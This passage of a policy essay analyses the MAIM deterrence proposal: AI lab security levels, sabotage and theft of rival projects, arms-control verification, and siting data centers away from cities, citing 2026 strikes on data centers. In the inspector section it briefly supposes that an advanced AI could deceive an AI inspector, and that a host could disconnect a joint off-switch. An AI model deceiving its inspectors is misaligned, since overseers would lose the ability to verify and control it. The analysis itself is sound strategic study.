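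Delaney writes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race could recommend that developers not pursue SL5. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects, and cyberattacks would work better, so a worried government would be less likely to use missiles. For people who prefer racing, he lists the opposite advice, including hardened data centers, distributed training and a credible commitment to retaliate severely. He doesn't choose between the two preferences.

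A compromise might let developers strongly protect the weights from theft while leaving the training run open to interruption. RAND's scale covers theft, and a saboteur can cut the power to a building without access to the weights inside.

This would not work very well for supporters of MAIM. Isolated networks, vetted staff and trusted hardware keep out both thieves and saboteurs, leaving mostly the building and its power supply exposed. Without quiet methods of sabotage, rivals would have only violent ones, which is the outcome Delaney's advice against SL5 is meant to avoid.

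### When criminals have better tools

An agreement that allowed protection against criminals but not against states would depend on states being more capable attackers than criminals. In RAND's scheme, their advantage consists mainly of skilled people, time, money, and the privileges of a state. AI is greatly reducing the need for skilled people. By 2026 leading models could find and exploit software flaws with little human help, so a criminal group with ten experts may be able to do hacking that once took a hundred.

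States would keep some advantages. They can recruit a developer's employees, intercept equipment on its way to a data center, demand help from telephone companies, and protect their hackers from arrest. But a developer that wanted to stop well-equipped criminals would need software secure against very skilled attacks, which would also stop many state hackers. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on AI, expects AI to automate attacks on every kind of system, so that organizations can no longer rely on obscurity.

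The security required at each RAND level rises as attackers improve, because the levels are defined by what attackers can do. A developer at SL3 must be able to stop criminal syndicates, so it has to improve as they do. An agreement that capped security at SL4 would therefore permit stronger protection every year. An agreement that limited developers to a fixed list of technical measures would avoid this, but it would leave the models increasingly exposed to theft by criminals.

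Delaney's reader also raises the possibility that defenders could use AI coding agents to check a developer's entire codebase and replace most of its staff, which would remove the best human sources for foreign spies. China might then give up on sabotage and, reluctant to use force, put its effort into its own project. Ordinary engineering would then end the mutual vulnerability without either government having decided to end it.

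States may keep an advantage over criminals in recruiting insiders and gaining physical access, where governments have long experience. That might be enough to keep projects open to sabotage. But those operations are slower and riskier than hacking from abroad, and a government that loses an agent inside a laboratory may not be able to replace him in time.

### Stolen weights

Weak security also lets rivals steal the finished model. Thiergart's main objection, in her Foresight Institute profile, is that unsafe models would spread to hostile states and non-state actors. A government that stole a model might guard it badly or share it with allies who did, and it would have no particular reason to keep the original developer's safeguards. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, because the second main part of their strategy is keeping dangerous AI from terrorists.

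A weakness left open for one government is also open to anyone else who finds it. American telephone companies had to build systems for court-ordered wiretaps, and in 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers had got into some of them. Leaving an AI laboratory exposed to China might also help Russia, North Korea or a criminal group, none of which would have promised anything in return.

Tampering is perhaps the most serious danger. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes malicious modification, along with theft and sabotage, in its case for a national security program. An intruder with enough access to stop a training run may also be able to plant the kind of hidden flaw described earlier. Unlike a stopped project, a flawed model in military use could endanger both sides. The parties could ban tampering and allow interruption, but the same access often permits both, and the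 victim might never discover the tampering.

Theft narrows the gap between rivals, which gives supporters of MAIM a good reply to part of this. The commenter beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article says stealing weights is arguably a maiming attack, since a state threatens others through the size of its lead. Delaney notes that if the laggard can keep stealing models deep into an intelligence recursion, there may never be a large lead, and so no need to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that Russia and other states with weak AI programs might prefer preventive war if they lose hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. On this view, letting a rival steal the weights is much less dangerous than leaving it with no option but war.

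Theft doesn't make the two sides equal, though. The United States had about five times China's share of computing performance in the dataset of AI supercomputers described earlier. If both countries ran the same model with hardware in that proportion, the Americans could run about five automated researchers for every Chinese one. Delaney himself says that China might not be competitive even with the same models. The thief would also have to keep stealing, because a two-month-old model might be badly out of date during a recursion.

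How much theft helps also depends on what one fears. A government that fears domination should be reassured when it gets a copy of the leading model, but someone who expects humans to lose control of superintelligence should be more worried, because two states could now attempt a recursion instead of one.

A state could reach SL5 for its model weights and still lose part of its lead, because research ideas can leak too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five-level scheme to these ideas and finds them harder to contain than weights, since they are scattered through code, documents and people's memories. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. The report lists 44 ways to attack them, compared with 38 for weights. Such leaks weaken the argument that good security would leave rivals with no choice but war. They don't help a rival that needs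 to stop a project, however, because knowing how a model works doesn't give the rival a way to disable it.

### A tacit understanding, a threat or a treaty

States could leave an understanding unspoken. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Schelling argued that rivals who cannot negotiate tend to settle on simple lines that both can recognize, such as using no poison gas at all. "No buried data centers" is such a line, but "no better than SL4" is not, because two honest engineers could disagree about whether a laboratory had exceeded SL4.

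Even the line against building underground has hardly been tested. Developers train above ground because it is cheaper, and they would do so without any understanding. Governments would learn whether an understanding existed only when somebody had a strong reason to build underground.

A state could also threaten anyone who fortified. The commenter thinks this would work for burial, because a government could announce in advance that it would sabotage any project that started building a large underground data center. Construction would take years, so there would be time to repeat the threat and act on it. But carrying out the threat would mean attacking another country's building site because it might later be hard to attack, and the policy would favor whichever state was better at sabotage. China and the United States would each want to impose the rule on the other without submitting to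 it themselves.

With information security, a government would have to announce that it would attack a rival for keeping its hackers out. Governments usually deny that they hack each other's companies. They might make this threat privately, but they could hardly defend it in public.

Threats against hardening also depend on reading intentions correctly. Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as a sign of hostile intent, but hardening alone is weaker evidence if peaceful states often harden too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state is planning a bid for dominance, and that 90 percent of states planning one would harden. Seeing the state harden would raise the rival's estimate to about 82 percent if only 5 percent of peaceful states would harden, but to only about 27 percent if 60 percent would. Refusing to talk may be more informative,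 although governments refuse inspections for many reasons.

American policy in 2026 is moving toward the second of those figures. In July, NIST, the American government's standards agency, published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which covers threats to AI data centers and gaps in their security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft carries out the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centers. The agenda of a NIST workshop (2026) that month included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a new standard for SL5. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, also includes capable states among the attackers that frontier data centers must expect.

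Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. They wrote it with frontier laboratories and government partners, as additions to NIST's existing catalog of security controls. The wider project has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, reports that the team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with laboratories, and that specialists from American intelligence agencies have taken part. The aim is to make secure data centers possible by 2028.

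None of this commits a laboratory to SL5. The standard is at version 0.1, and the companies could help write it and then decide that it costs too much. Nevo describes the goal as giving the government and industry the option of SL5 in case it becomes strategically important. Still, these are large efforts toward what an agreement would forbid, so it is hard to claim that a tacit understanding against SL5 exists.

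The United States and China are also making diplomatic progress on AI, but on other subjects. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents and expected the next exchange by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On November 10, a week before a planned meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

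Bessent's published agenda doesn't include fortification or sabotage, but the incident channel could still support a tacit understanding. A government that lost a training run could ask whether the other side was responsible, and one that began a large excavation could explain its purpose without admitting that it was leaving its projects open to attack. However, the channel is for alerting each other to serious incidents, and a body like the Standing Consultative Commission would also need agreed rules for judging complaints.

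A treaty looks unlikely. Two-thirds of the U.S. Senate would have to approve it, and many senators would be voting to leave their own states' data centers open to Chinese attack. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Beijing would probably be suspicious, since a freeze on protection would favor the country with better hackers and more hardware.

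Timing would also make a treaty difficult. Thiergart and colleagues began with the requirements that developers must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. They say this work must start now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. A government that wanted to prevent SL5 would therefore have to object to plans for facilities before any of the protection existed. At that stage, a rival that only wanted to keep its options open would look the same as one that had decided to harden.

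## Transparency that also helps a saboteur

Inspections could help a government tell a cautious rival from one preparing a bid for dominance, but they would also help it plan an attack. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how soldiers guard it and where its power comes from. Arms control negotiators normally try to limit such leaks. Under MAIM they could be an advantage, because the proposal depends on each state being able to disable the other's project.

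### Why this problem makes agreements rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to limiting arms. In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, there is no deal.

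A simplified version with arbitrary numbers shows how the first requirement works. Suppose a state that cheats has a 10 percent chance each year of completing a banned weapon. The weapon would leave it 100 better off than if it were punished, a year's work on it costs 2, and keeping the agreement is worth 20 more than being punished. A year of cheating then has an expected gain of 10 − 2 = 8. The state forfeits the 20 if it completes the weapon, which everyone notices, or if monitors catch it first. If monitors catch an unfinished effort with probability *t*, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*), which equals the expected gain when *t* is one-third. If the weapon were worth 150, *t* would have to be about 0.61, so a rival has to watch more closely when a state could gain more by cheating.

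If monitoring gave no military advantage, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitored state could accept enough monitoring to make cheating pointless. So fear of cheating alone does not explain why agreements are rare.

In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the office that ran both his personal security and the concealment of the weapons programs. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

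Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they would have revealed its weakness. The Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would stop trusting British promises of protection if it found out. A government that is behind in AI might refuse inspections for the same reason. The naval treaties of the period succeeded because battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them. Satellites later made it possible to check compliance with the ABM Treaty in a similar way.

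According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can help adversaries reach agreements.

### Why AI is a hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make the trade-off most severe. It compares 24 weapon technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

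| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range rockets since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections at tolerable risk | Drones, cyber weapons, modern space systems: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone." One of their examples resembles the problem with MAIM. Inspecting civilian drone factories could confirm that they were not making armed drones, but it could also show an adversary which factories to bomb in wartime or sabotage in peacetime.

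In their 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Checking what a model is for would probably require disclosing its algorithms, training data and planned uses. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's army. They prefer an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for instance through digital watermarks or special hardware.

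This would be of limited use for MAIM, because an intelligence recursion could begin in a commercial laboratory, on ordinary chips, with nothing military about it. The cartel also depends on the assumption that reaching AGI first would not give a state an overwhelming advantage, whereas MAIM is based on the fear that it would.

States could probably verify where each other's AI hardware is and how much each has, because a very large AI data center is difficult to mistake for anything else. Verifying what the hardware is doing is much harder.

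### Turning the cost into a benefit

Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, warns that transparency may calm a rival's suspicions but tends to make the rival better at attacking. In the earlier model of sabotage, being better at attacking raises *p*, the chance that sabotage works, and a state holds back from racing only if *p* is high. A supporter of MAIM can therefore welcome this improvement in a rival's ability to attack, which other arms control experts try to prevent.

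If inspections convince a rival that a project is harmless, the rival has no reason to sabotage it, even if sabotage would be easy. Ideally, inspections would make real bids for dominance easier to stop while keeping ordinary projects safe from attack.

A state that has studied its rival's data centers to stop a recursion could also use that knowledge to damage the rival's economy in a war over Taiwan. A small improvement in sabotage could do more harm than good, too. In the earlier example, the rival attacked whenever *p* was between 0.3 and 0.8. Inspections that raised *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 would lead the rival to attack a project it would otherwise have left alone, unless they also showed the project to be harmless.

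A state might disclose three main things:

| Disclosure | How it reassures a rival | How it helps a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Location of data centers | Shows there are no hidden sites, if the list is complete | Shows where to strike |
| Amount of computing hardware | Shows whether a site could support a recursion | Shows which sites matter most |
| Type of use | Distinguishes a recursion from ordinary services | Shows which project to disable, and when |

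**Location.** Disclosing the largest sites would change little, since satellites have already found them. Disclosing small or well-disguised sites would matter more. To prevent smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that calculate their own position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers. That would show which country a chip was in, but not which building. They also want licensing records for every advanced chip. If governments exchanged those records, each would have a nearly complete map of the other's hardware.

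Disclosing the amount of hardware a project has could weaken MAIM. A rival that expected to cripple the project by disabling one site might learn that the project's owner could move the work to 20 others. Transparency supports mutual vulnerability only if the projects are vulnerable, and a state with plenty of spare capacity might be glad to advertise it.

A rival most wants to know how a project is using its chips, and this information goes out of date fastest. The same chips could serve customers in the morning and run automated researchers in the afternoon, so an annual inspection would prove very little. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that need permission to switch between training models and running them. This would not settle the question, because a recursion would involve both training models and running them as automated researchers.

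Any of these disclosures would also be valuable to people outside the agreement. Hackers who stole the inspection files, for example, would have a list of targets. Each government would therefore have to guard its rival's secrets about as carefully as its own.

### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent for inspections, grew out of President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union allow unarmed observation flights over their territory. The Soviet Union dismissed the idea as espionage. It had more to lose from such flights because it kept far more secret than the United States did.

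Governments signed the Open Skies Treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. It let members fly over one another's entire territory at short notice, mainly to observe conventional forces. It limited camera resolution so that observers could tell a tank from a truck but not study either in detail, and it gave every member access to the pictures. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and China never joined.

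The treaty is a good precedent for disclosing where data centers are, but a poor one for disclosing how they are used, because aerial cameras can't show what a data center is computing. Its members accepted the flights when an attack seemed unlikely and the pictures would do little damage, which is when Coe and Vaynman would expect an agreement. They weren't trying to stay open to attack. MAIM would require two governments that were already threatening to sabotage each other to accept much more intrusive inspections.

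### Inspectors that report only a verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues hope for AI inspectors that would check on site how a facility is used without revealing the project's code. The rival might learn only whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models. A human inspector could not guarantee this, because people remember what they have seen and may repeat it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible" and think it could be especially useful later, if AI development needs less hardware and becomes easier to hide.

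A cruder version of this helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. The United States first demanded inspections of any missile facility at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories. As Coe and Vaynman recount, the Americans devised a sensor for the exit of a missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones.

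An AI inspector would have a harder job. A missile has a fixed size and shape, while a recursion might look much like the ordinary use of AI to write software. The host could show the inspector one set of code and run another. Each side would also distrust an inspector built by the other. The host would suspect it of sending secrets home, and the rival would suspect it of being rigged. Coe and Vaynman describe the same two fears about human third parties, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections shows that the fear of spying can be justified. If the project being inspected had already produced an AI much more capable than the inspector, that AI might be able to deceive it.

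If these problems could be solved, a verdict would reassure a rival about a harmless project without making sabotage any easier. An ordinary arms control agreement needs exactly that, but such a verdict would do nothing to preserve mutual vulnerability. After a bad verdict, the rival would know it had a reason to attack but would have learned nothing about how to do so.

Inspections would not give a rival what it needs for sabotage, so it would have to look elsewhere. It could still find a large building by satellite and strike it physically. Quieter sabotage depends on details that the inspections would be designed to hide, and the rival would have to get those by spying.

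Hendrycks and colleagues list espionage and verification as ways to get information about a project, and sabotage and "joint off-switches" as ways to stop it, so they do not rely on inspections for both. A joint off-switch would let a rival stop a project directly, so nobody would have to leave security weak. But the project's host might find a way to disconnect the switch, and would have the strongest reason to do so just as the project was about to succeed.

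### Sabotaging the wrong project

Without inspections, a state could easily attack a harmless project. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of AI projects are bids for dominance, and that its intelligence agencies flag 80 percent of those bids and 10 percent of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 of the 50 bids and 95 of the 950 others, so only about 30 percent of the flagged projects would be bids for dominance.

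| False alarms among other projects | Real bids flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged project is a real bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |

Most of the improvement comes from clearing harmless projects. If the agencies caught every real bid but still flagged 10 percent of harmless projects, only 34 percent of the flagged projects would be real bids.

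In the model of sabotage, a rival that is unsure whether a project is a real bid should multiply *pD*, the harm it expects to prevent, by the probability that the bid is real, and attack only if the result exceeds the cost *E*. With *p* = 0.9, *D* = 100 and *E* = 30, an attack on a flagged project is worth about 27 with poor intelligence and 73 with good intelligence, so the rival would attack only with good intelligence. Better information therefore makes the rival's threat against real bids more credible.

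With higher stakes, the rival would attack even with poor intelligence. If *D* is 1,000, attacking a flagged project is worth about 267, although seven in ten of the rival's targets would be harmless.

False alarms also reduce the reward for holding back. A rival might review a harmless project four times a year, with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm each time. If its errors are independent, the project has a 34 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that year. If the false alarm rate is 1 percent, the chance is about 4 percent. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms would make any agreement harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished.

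The result also depends on the guess that only 5 percent of projects are bids. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. If half of all projects were bids, even the poorer intelligence would be right 89 percent of the time. The rival's main problem would then be deciding which of many worrying projects to attack, and when.

### Whether the threats can come first

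In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis calls it circular to use the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspections. A government would threaten to sabotage a project that crossed some red line, but it might already need inspections to tell whether the project had crossed it.

Abecassis sees one way out, which is to threaten things the government can already see, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He says this seems unprecedented and expects states to resist such blackmail. He adds that anything they disclosed under pressure would need very careful checking.

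Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can start with what each state can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification." Intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects and need little reason to. States would be slow to set up inspections without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage would give them one.

This partly answers the objection, because a government needs less evidence to ask for an inspection than to justify an attack. A government that thinks a project has a 30 percent chance of being a bid for dominance has good reason to ask what is going on there. If the owner lets inspectors in and they find nothing, both sides are safer.

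If the owner refuses inspections, Hendrycks and Khoja would count that, combined with hardening, as a sign of hostile intent, but the Iraq case is a reason not to read too much into a refusal. Suppose every real bidder refuses, as do 60 percent of the other owners, who want to protect military or commercial secrets. A flagged project whose owner refuses would still be a real bid only about 41 percent of the time.

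Hendrycks and Khoja also answer Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who argues that MAIM would be unstable because states cannot observe each other's AI development well and a sudden advance could catch them off guard. They agree that both problems make conflict more likely, but say the problems come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. In their view, MAIM at least offers ways to reduce them.

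They are right that governments would worry about hidden projects in any such race. In her chapter of a joint publication, Sarah Kreps similarly sees uncertainty about rivals' progress as the main danger before AGI arrives, and thinks a more transparent race could be safer. But MAIM requires better information than some alternatives do, because a government that threatens to sabotage a particular kind of research must be able to recognize that research in time and convince its rival that it can. A government that plans only to defend itself can manage with a vague idea of its rival's progress.

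### When only one side is exposed

The argument for exposure assumes that both sides are exposed. During the Cold War, American officials thought their country's openness put them at a disadvantage, because Soviet analysts could read in the press the kinds of things Americans had to learn by spying. Coe and Vaynman explain that this imbalance led the United States to favor inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them. They expect agreements to be easier between two open societies than between an open one and a closed one.

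The United States and China may have a similar problem. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect AI breakthroughs to stay fairly visible because companies profit from publicizing them, but they warn that a visible commercial program could also hide a military one. American companies face a freer press than Chinese ones, so China may be able to learn more without inspections than the United States can, and have less to gain from them. Even if American projects are easier to monitor, they might be harder to sabotage. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable even if it wanted to, because the industry is large, has a lot of duplication and is mostly privately owned.

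One-sided exposure is worse for the exposed state than no transparency. Suppose sabotage would stop one state's project 90 percent of the time and the other's only 20 percent. With the numbers used earlier, the first state gives up the race and the second carries on. The first state would soon see that it had restrained only itself, and would start to hide or harden its projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can push even reluctant states into arrangements that benefit both sides. That may work against a state whose projects are already visible and easy to disable. It is less likely to work against a secretive state with well-protected projects, because its rival would know little about what to threaten and might be unable to carry out the threat.

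## Data centers away from cities

A rival that could not learn enough about a project to sabotage it quietly might attack its data center instead. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build large AI data centers in remote areas, so that such an attack would not put cities "into the crossfire." They base this advice on a nuclear precedent, writing that the superpowers intentionally placed missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers, but they give no source for it.

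### Fewer deaths and a more believable threat

Putting data centers away from cities would have two effects, and the paper mentions only the first, which is that fewer people would die in an attack. A missile that missed, or a drone that air defenses shot down, would land in a field instead of on an apartment block.

Location also affects the attacker's decision. A government that would kill hundreds of civilians by striking a data center can expect fierce retaliation, so it may hold back. The data center's owner can guess this and discount the threat. Attacking a site in the desert risks less retaliation (it lowers *E* in the earlier model of sabotage), so the threat is easier to believe. Delaney mentions both the lives saved and the lower risk of escalation when he recommends remote sites, and he adds that they should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure.

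Putting a data center in a city is therefore a kind of hardening, because the people nearby make it harder to attack. A state that gave up bunkers and air defenses but built its main data center downtown would still have some protection.

Distance from cities does not help against hackers, who can reach a computer anywhere. It also would not help against the most extreme attack on Delaney's list, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would damage electronics across much of the United States.

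In nuclear strategy, city avoidance was up to the attacker. McNamara said in 1962 that sparing Soviet cities would give the Soviets a reason to spare American ones. Hendrycks and colleagues instead ask the target's owner to build data centers away from cities. The two kinds of restraint depend on each other, since an attacker that wants to spare a city can't easily do so if the target is inside it.

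### Where the superpowers put their missiles

Most American missile silos are in thinly populated areas, but low population was only one reason for choosing those sites. The first Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force deployed in 1962, had a shorter range than planned, but from Malmstrom, in northern Montana, they could still reach Soviet targets over the Arctic. The northern interior was also far from the oceans, which allowed more warning of missiles from Soviet submarines. The missiles also needed a great deal of land. The Air Force spaced silos several kilometers apart so that one warhead could not destroy two, and a field of 150 missiles spread over thousands of square kilometers of ranches and wheat farms. The need for land alone would have ruled out suburbs.

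The Air Force built missile sites near cities when other considerations favored those locations. In the early 1960s it put 18 Titan II missiles around Tucson, Arizona, a city of more than 200,000 people, over the objections of a local group called the Committee Against Ringing Tucson with Titans.

The paper's claim about command facilities is weaker, because several were in or near cities. The Strategic Air Command ran American bombers and missiles from a base just outside Omaha, the Pentagon is across the Potomac from Washington, and Soviet leaders had bunkers in and around Moscow.

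Distance from missile silos also protected people less than one might expect. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that a Soviet attack on the American silos alone would kill between 2 million and 20 million people, mostly through fallout drifting downwind. AI data centers are an easier case because a conventional warhead does most of its damage within a few hundred meters. A few kilometers of empty land would therefore protect a data center's neighbors better than hundreds of kilometers protected people downwind of the silos.

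The history of missile defense fits the advice better. The Army planned to put nuclear-armed Sentinel interceptors near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities, partly because its short-range interceptor could protect only nearby targets. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, began organizing against a nearby site in late 1968, and in January 1969 more than a thousand people came to a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts. Some residents feared an accident, and others thought the interceptors would make their town a target. The Nixon administration stopped work in February and announced a month later that it would defend missile fields instead.

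The protests were only one cause. Nixon also said that even a heavy defense could not prevent catastrophic losses in the cities, and that the Soviets might see such a defense as preparation for an attack. But the residents helped move a military target away from large populations, for roughly the reason Hendrycks and colleagues give.

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to defend its capital, contrary to the advice to keep targets away from cities. The Soviet interceptors stood around Moscow, a city of about seven million people, and American planners assigned extra missiles to destroy them. The treaty's one rule about distance, in an agreed statement, required each country's two defended areas to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart. Its purpose was to keep the two areas from merging into a wider defense, not to spare civilians.

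### Where AI data centers stand in 2026

Developers choose sites mainly for access to electricity. A site that needs a gigawatt has to be near large power lines, a gas pipeline or a power plant, and it needs hundreds of hectares of flat land, good fiber-optic connections and a cooperative local government. Thousands of workers have to live within reach during construction, although a finished site may employ only a few hundred. These requirements tend to lead developers to the edges of cities. The distances and populations below are approximate.

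| Site | Nearest sizable city | Distance from its center | People in that city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | 15 km, inside the city | 610,000 |
| New Carlisle | South Bend, Indiana | 20 km | 100,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | 10 km | 130,000 |
| Prometheus | Columbus, Ohio | 25 km | 930,000 |

None of these data centers is as remote as a Montana missile silo. Colossus 2 is the worst placed, since it occupies a former warehouse near homes in Memphis. The others might be remote enough for a well-aimed conventional strike. Meta's Hyperion, under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana, comes closer to what the paper recommends. The parish has about 20,000 people. Meta chose it for land and power and has not publicly cited deterrence as a reason.

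How far a data center can be from its users depends on what its computers do. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so a user 1,500 kilometers away waits about 15 milliseconds longer for a signal's round trip. A chatbot often takes several hundred milliseconds to begin its answer, so nobody would notice the added delay. Training is even less sensitive to distance from users, because the chips mostly communicate with each other. An intelligence recursion could run almost anywhere with enough power. This helps the proposal, because rivals would want to stop that work most.

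Financial trading, online games and live calls tolerate much less delay. Ordinary cloud services are also constrained because their operators keep copies of the same data in several buildings and constantly synchronize them. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its regions into at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometers of each other. A cloud region that serves a city's banks can therefore move to the suburbs, but not easily to a distant desert.

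### What the law requires

The main treaty on this subject is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. Article 58 requires governments to avoid, as far as feasible, locating military objectives "within or near densely populated areas." China, Russia, Ukraine and the Gulf states have joined the protocol. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though its military manual also calls for feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty binding on every state.

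Article 58 covers only military objectives, and a commercial data center normally isn't one. Under Article 52 it becomes one if it makes an effective contribution to military action, through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A center that processes satellite images for an army at war probably meets this test, while one that serves only shops and hospitals does not. Many centers do both kinds of work, and an attacker must then cancel the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data and interrupted services count as such harm.

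A strike to prevent superintelligence fits these rules badly. Article 52 requires a definite advantage, but the advantage from such a strike would depend on a forecast of what AI could do in the future. A government could argue that a project's purpose was military dominance, but it would need good evidence. If the two countries were at peace, it would first have to justify using force at all.

Article 51 of the protocol does support the paper's advice. It forbids using civilians to shield a military objective, so a government that put a military AI project in a city to deter attacks would be breaking the law. Article 56 complicates the advice by also asking governments to avoid placing military objectives near nuclear power plants. These plants attract developers short of electricity, and Amazon has a data center campus beside one in rural Pennsylvania. A site like that is far from large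 cities, but a missile strike there could release radiation.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

On March 1, 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, an advisory firm for data center operators, which considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size. The strikes shut down two of AWS's three zones in the Emirates. Several large banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions.

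Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site because it ran workloads for the American military. Amazon declined to comment. An Air Force contractor told reporters that classified work stays in facilities inside the United States but that some contractor data might have been affected. *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, an analysis from the Iranian news agency Mehr, argues that a data center serving both an economy and an army has lost its immunity as a civilian facility. The law does not go that far, because the civilian users would still count in judging whether an attack was excessive.

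The damage has lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that by September Amazon had told customers to move their data elsewhere, and some customers in both countries had permanently lost data.

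Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centers that autumn. Russian strikes in late September damaged at least six Ukrainian centers, and one on September 23 disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones hit three centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company that also develops AI.

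The three Yandex sites are a rough test of the advice because their surroundings differ. Sasovo is a town of about 25,000 people some 300 kilometers from Moscow, while the Vladimir center is in a city of about 350,000. The Vladimir attack also damaged electrical substations and cut power to parts of the city, according to Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*, and crews had to restore heating and water. The Sasovo strike mostly harmed people far away, by disrupting services that Russian Railways, a mobile operator and many businesses depended on. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) quotes a dating app founder who feared losing three years of work and whose 8,000 users could not open the app.

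On October 14 Ukrainian drones attacked Balakovo, where Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building a data center. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports one death and damage to several residential buildings. NV's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026) reports that the drones also targeted energy infrastructure next to the site. It therefore isn't clear how much of the harm came from the attack on the data center.

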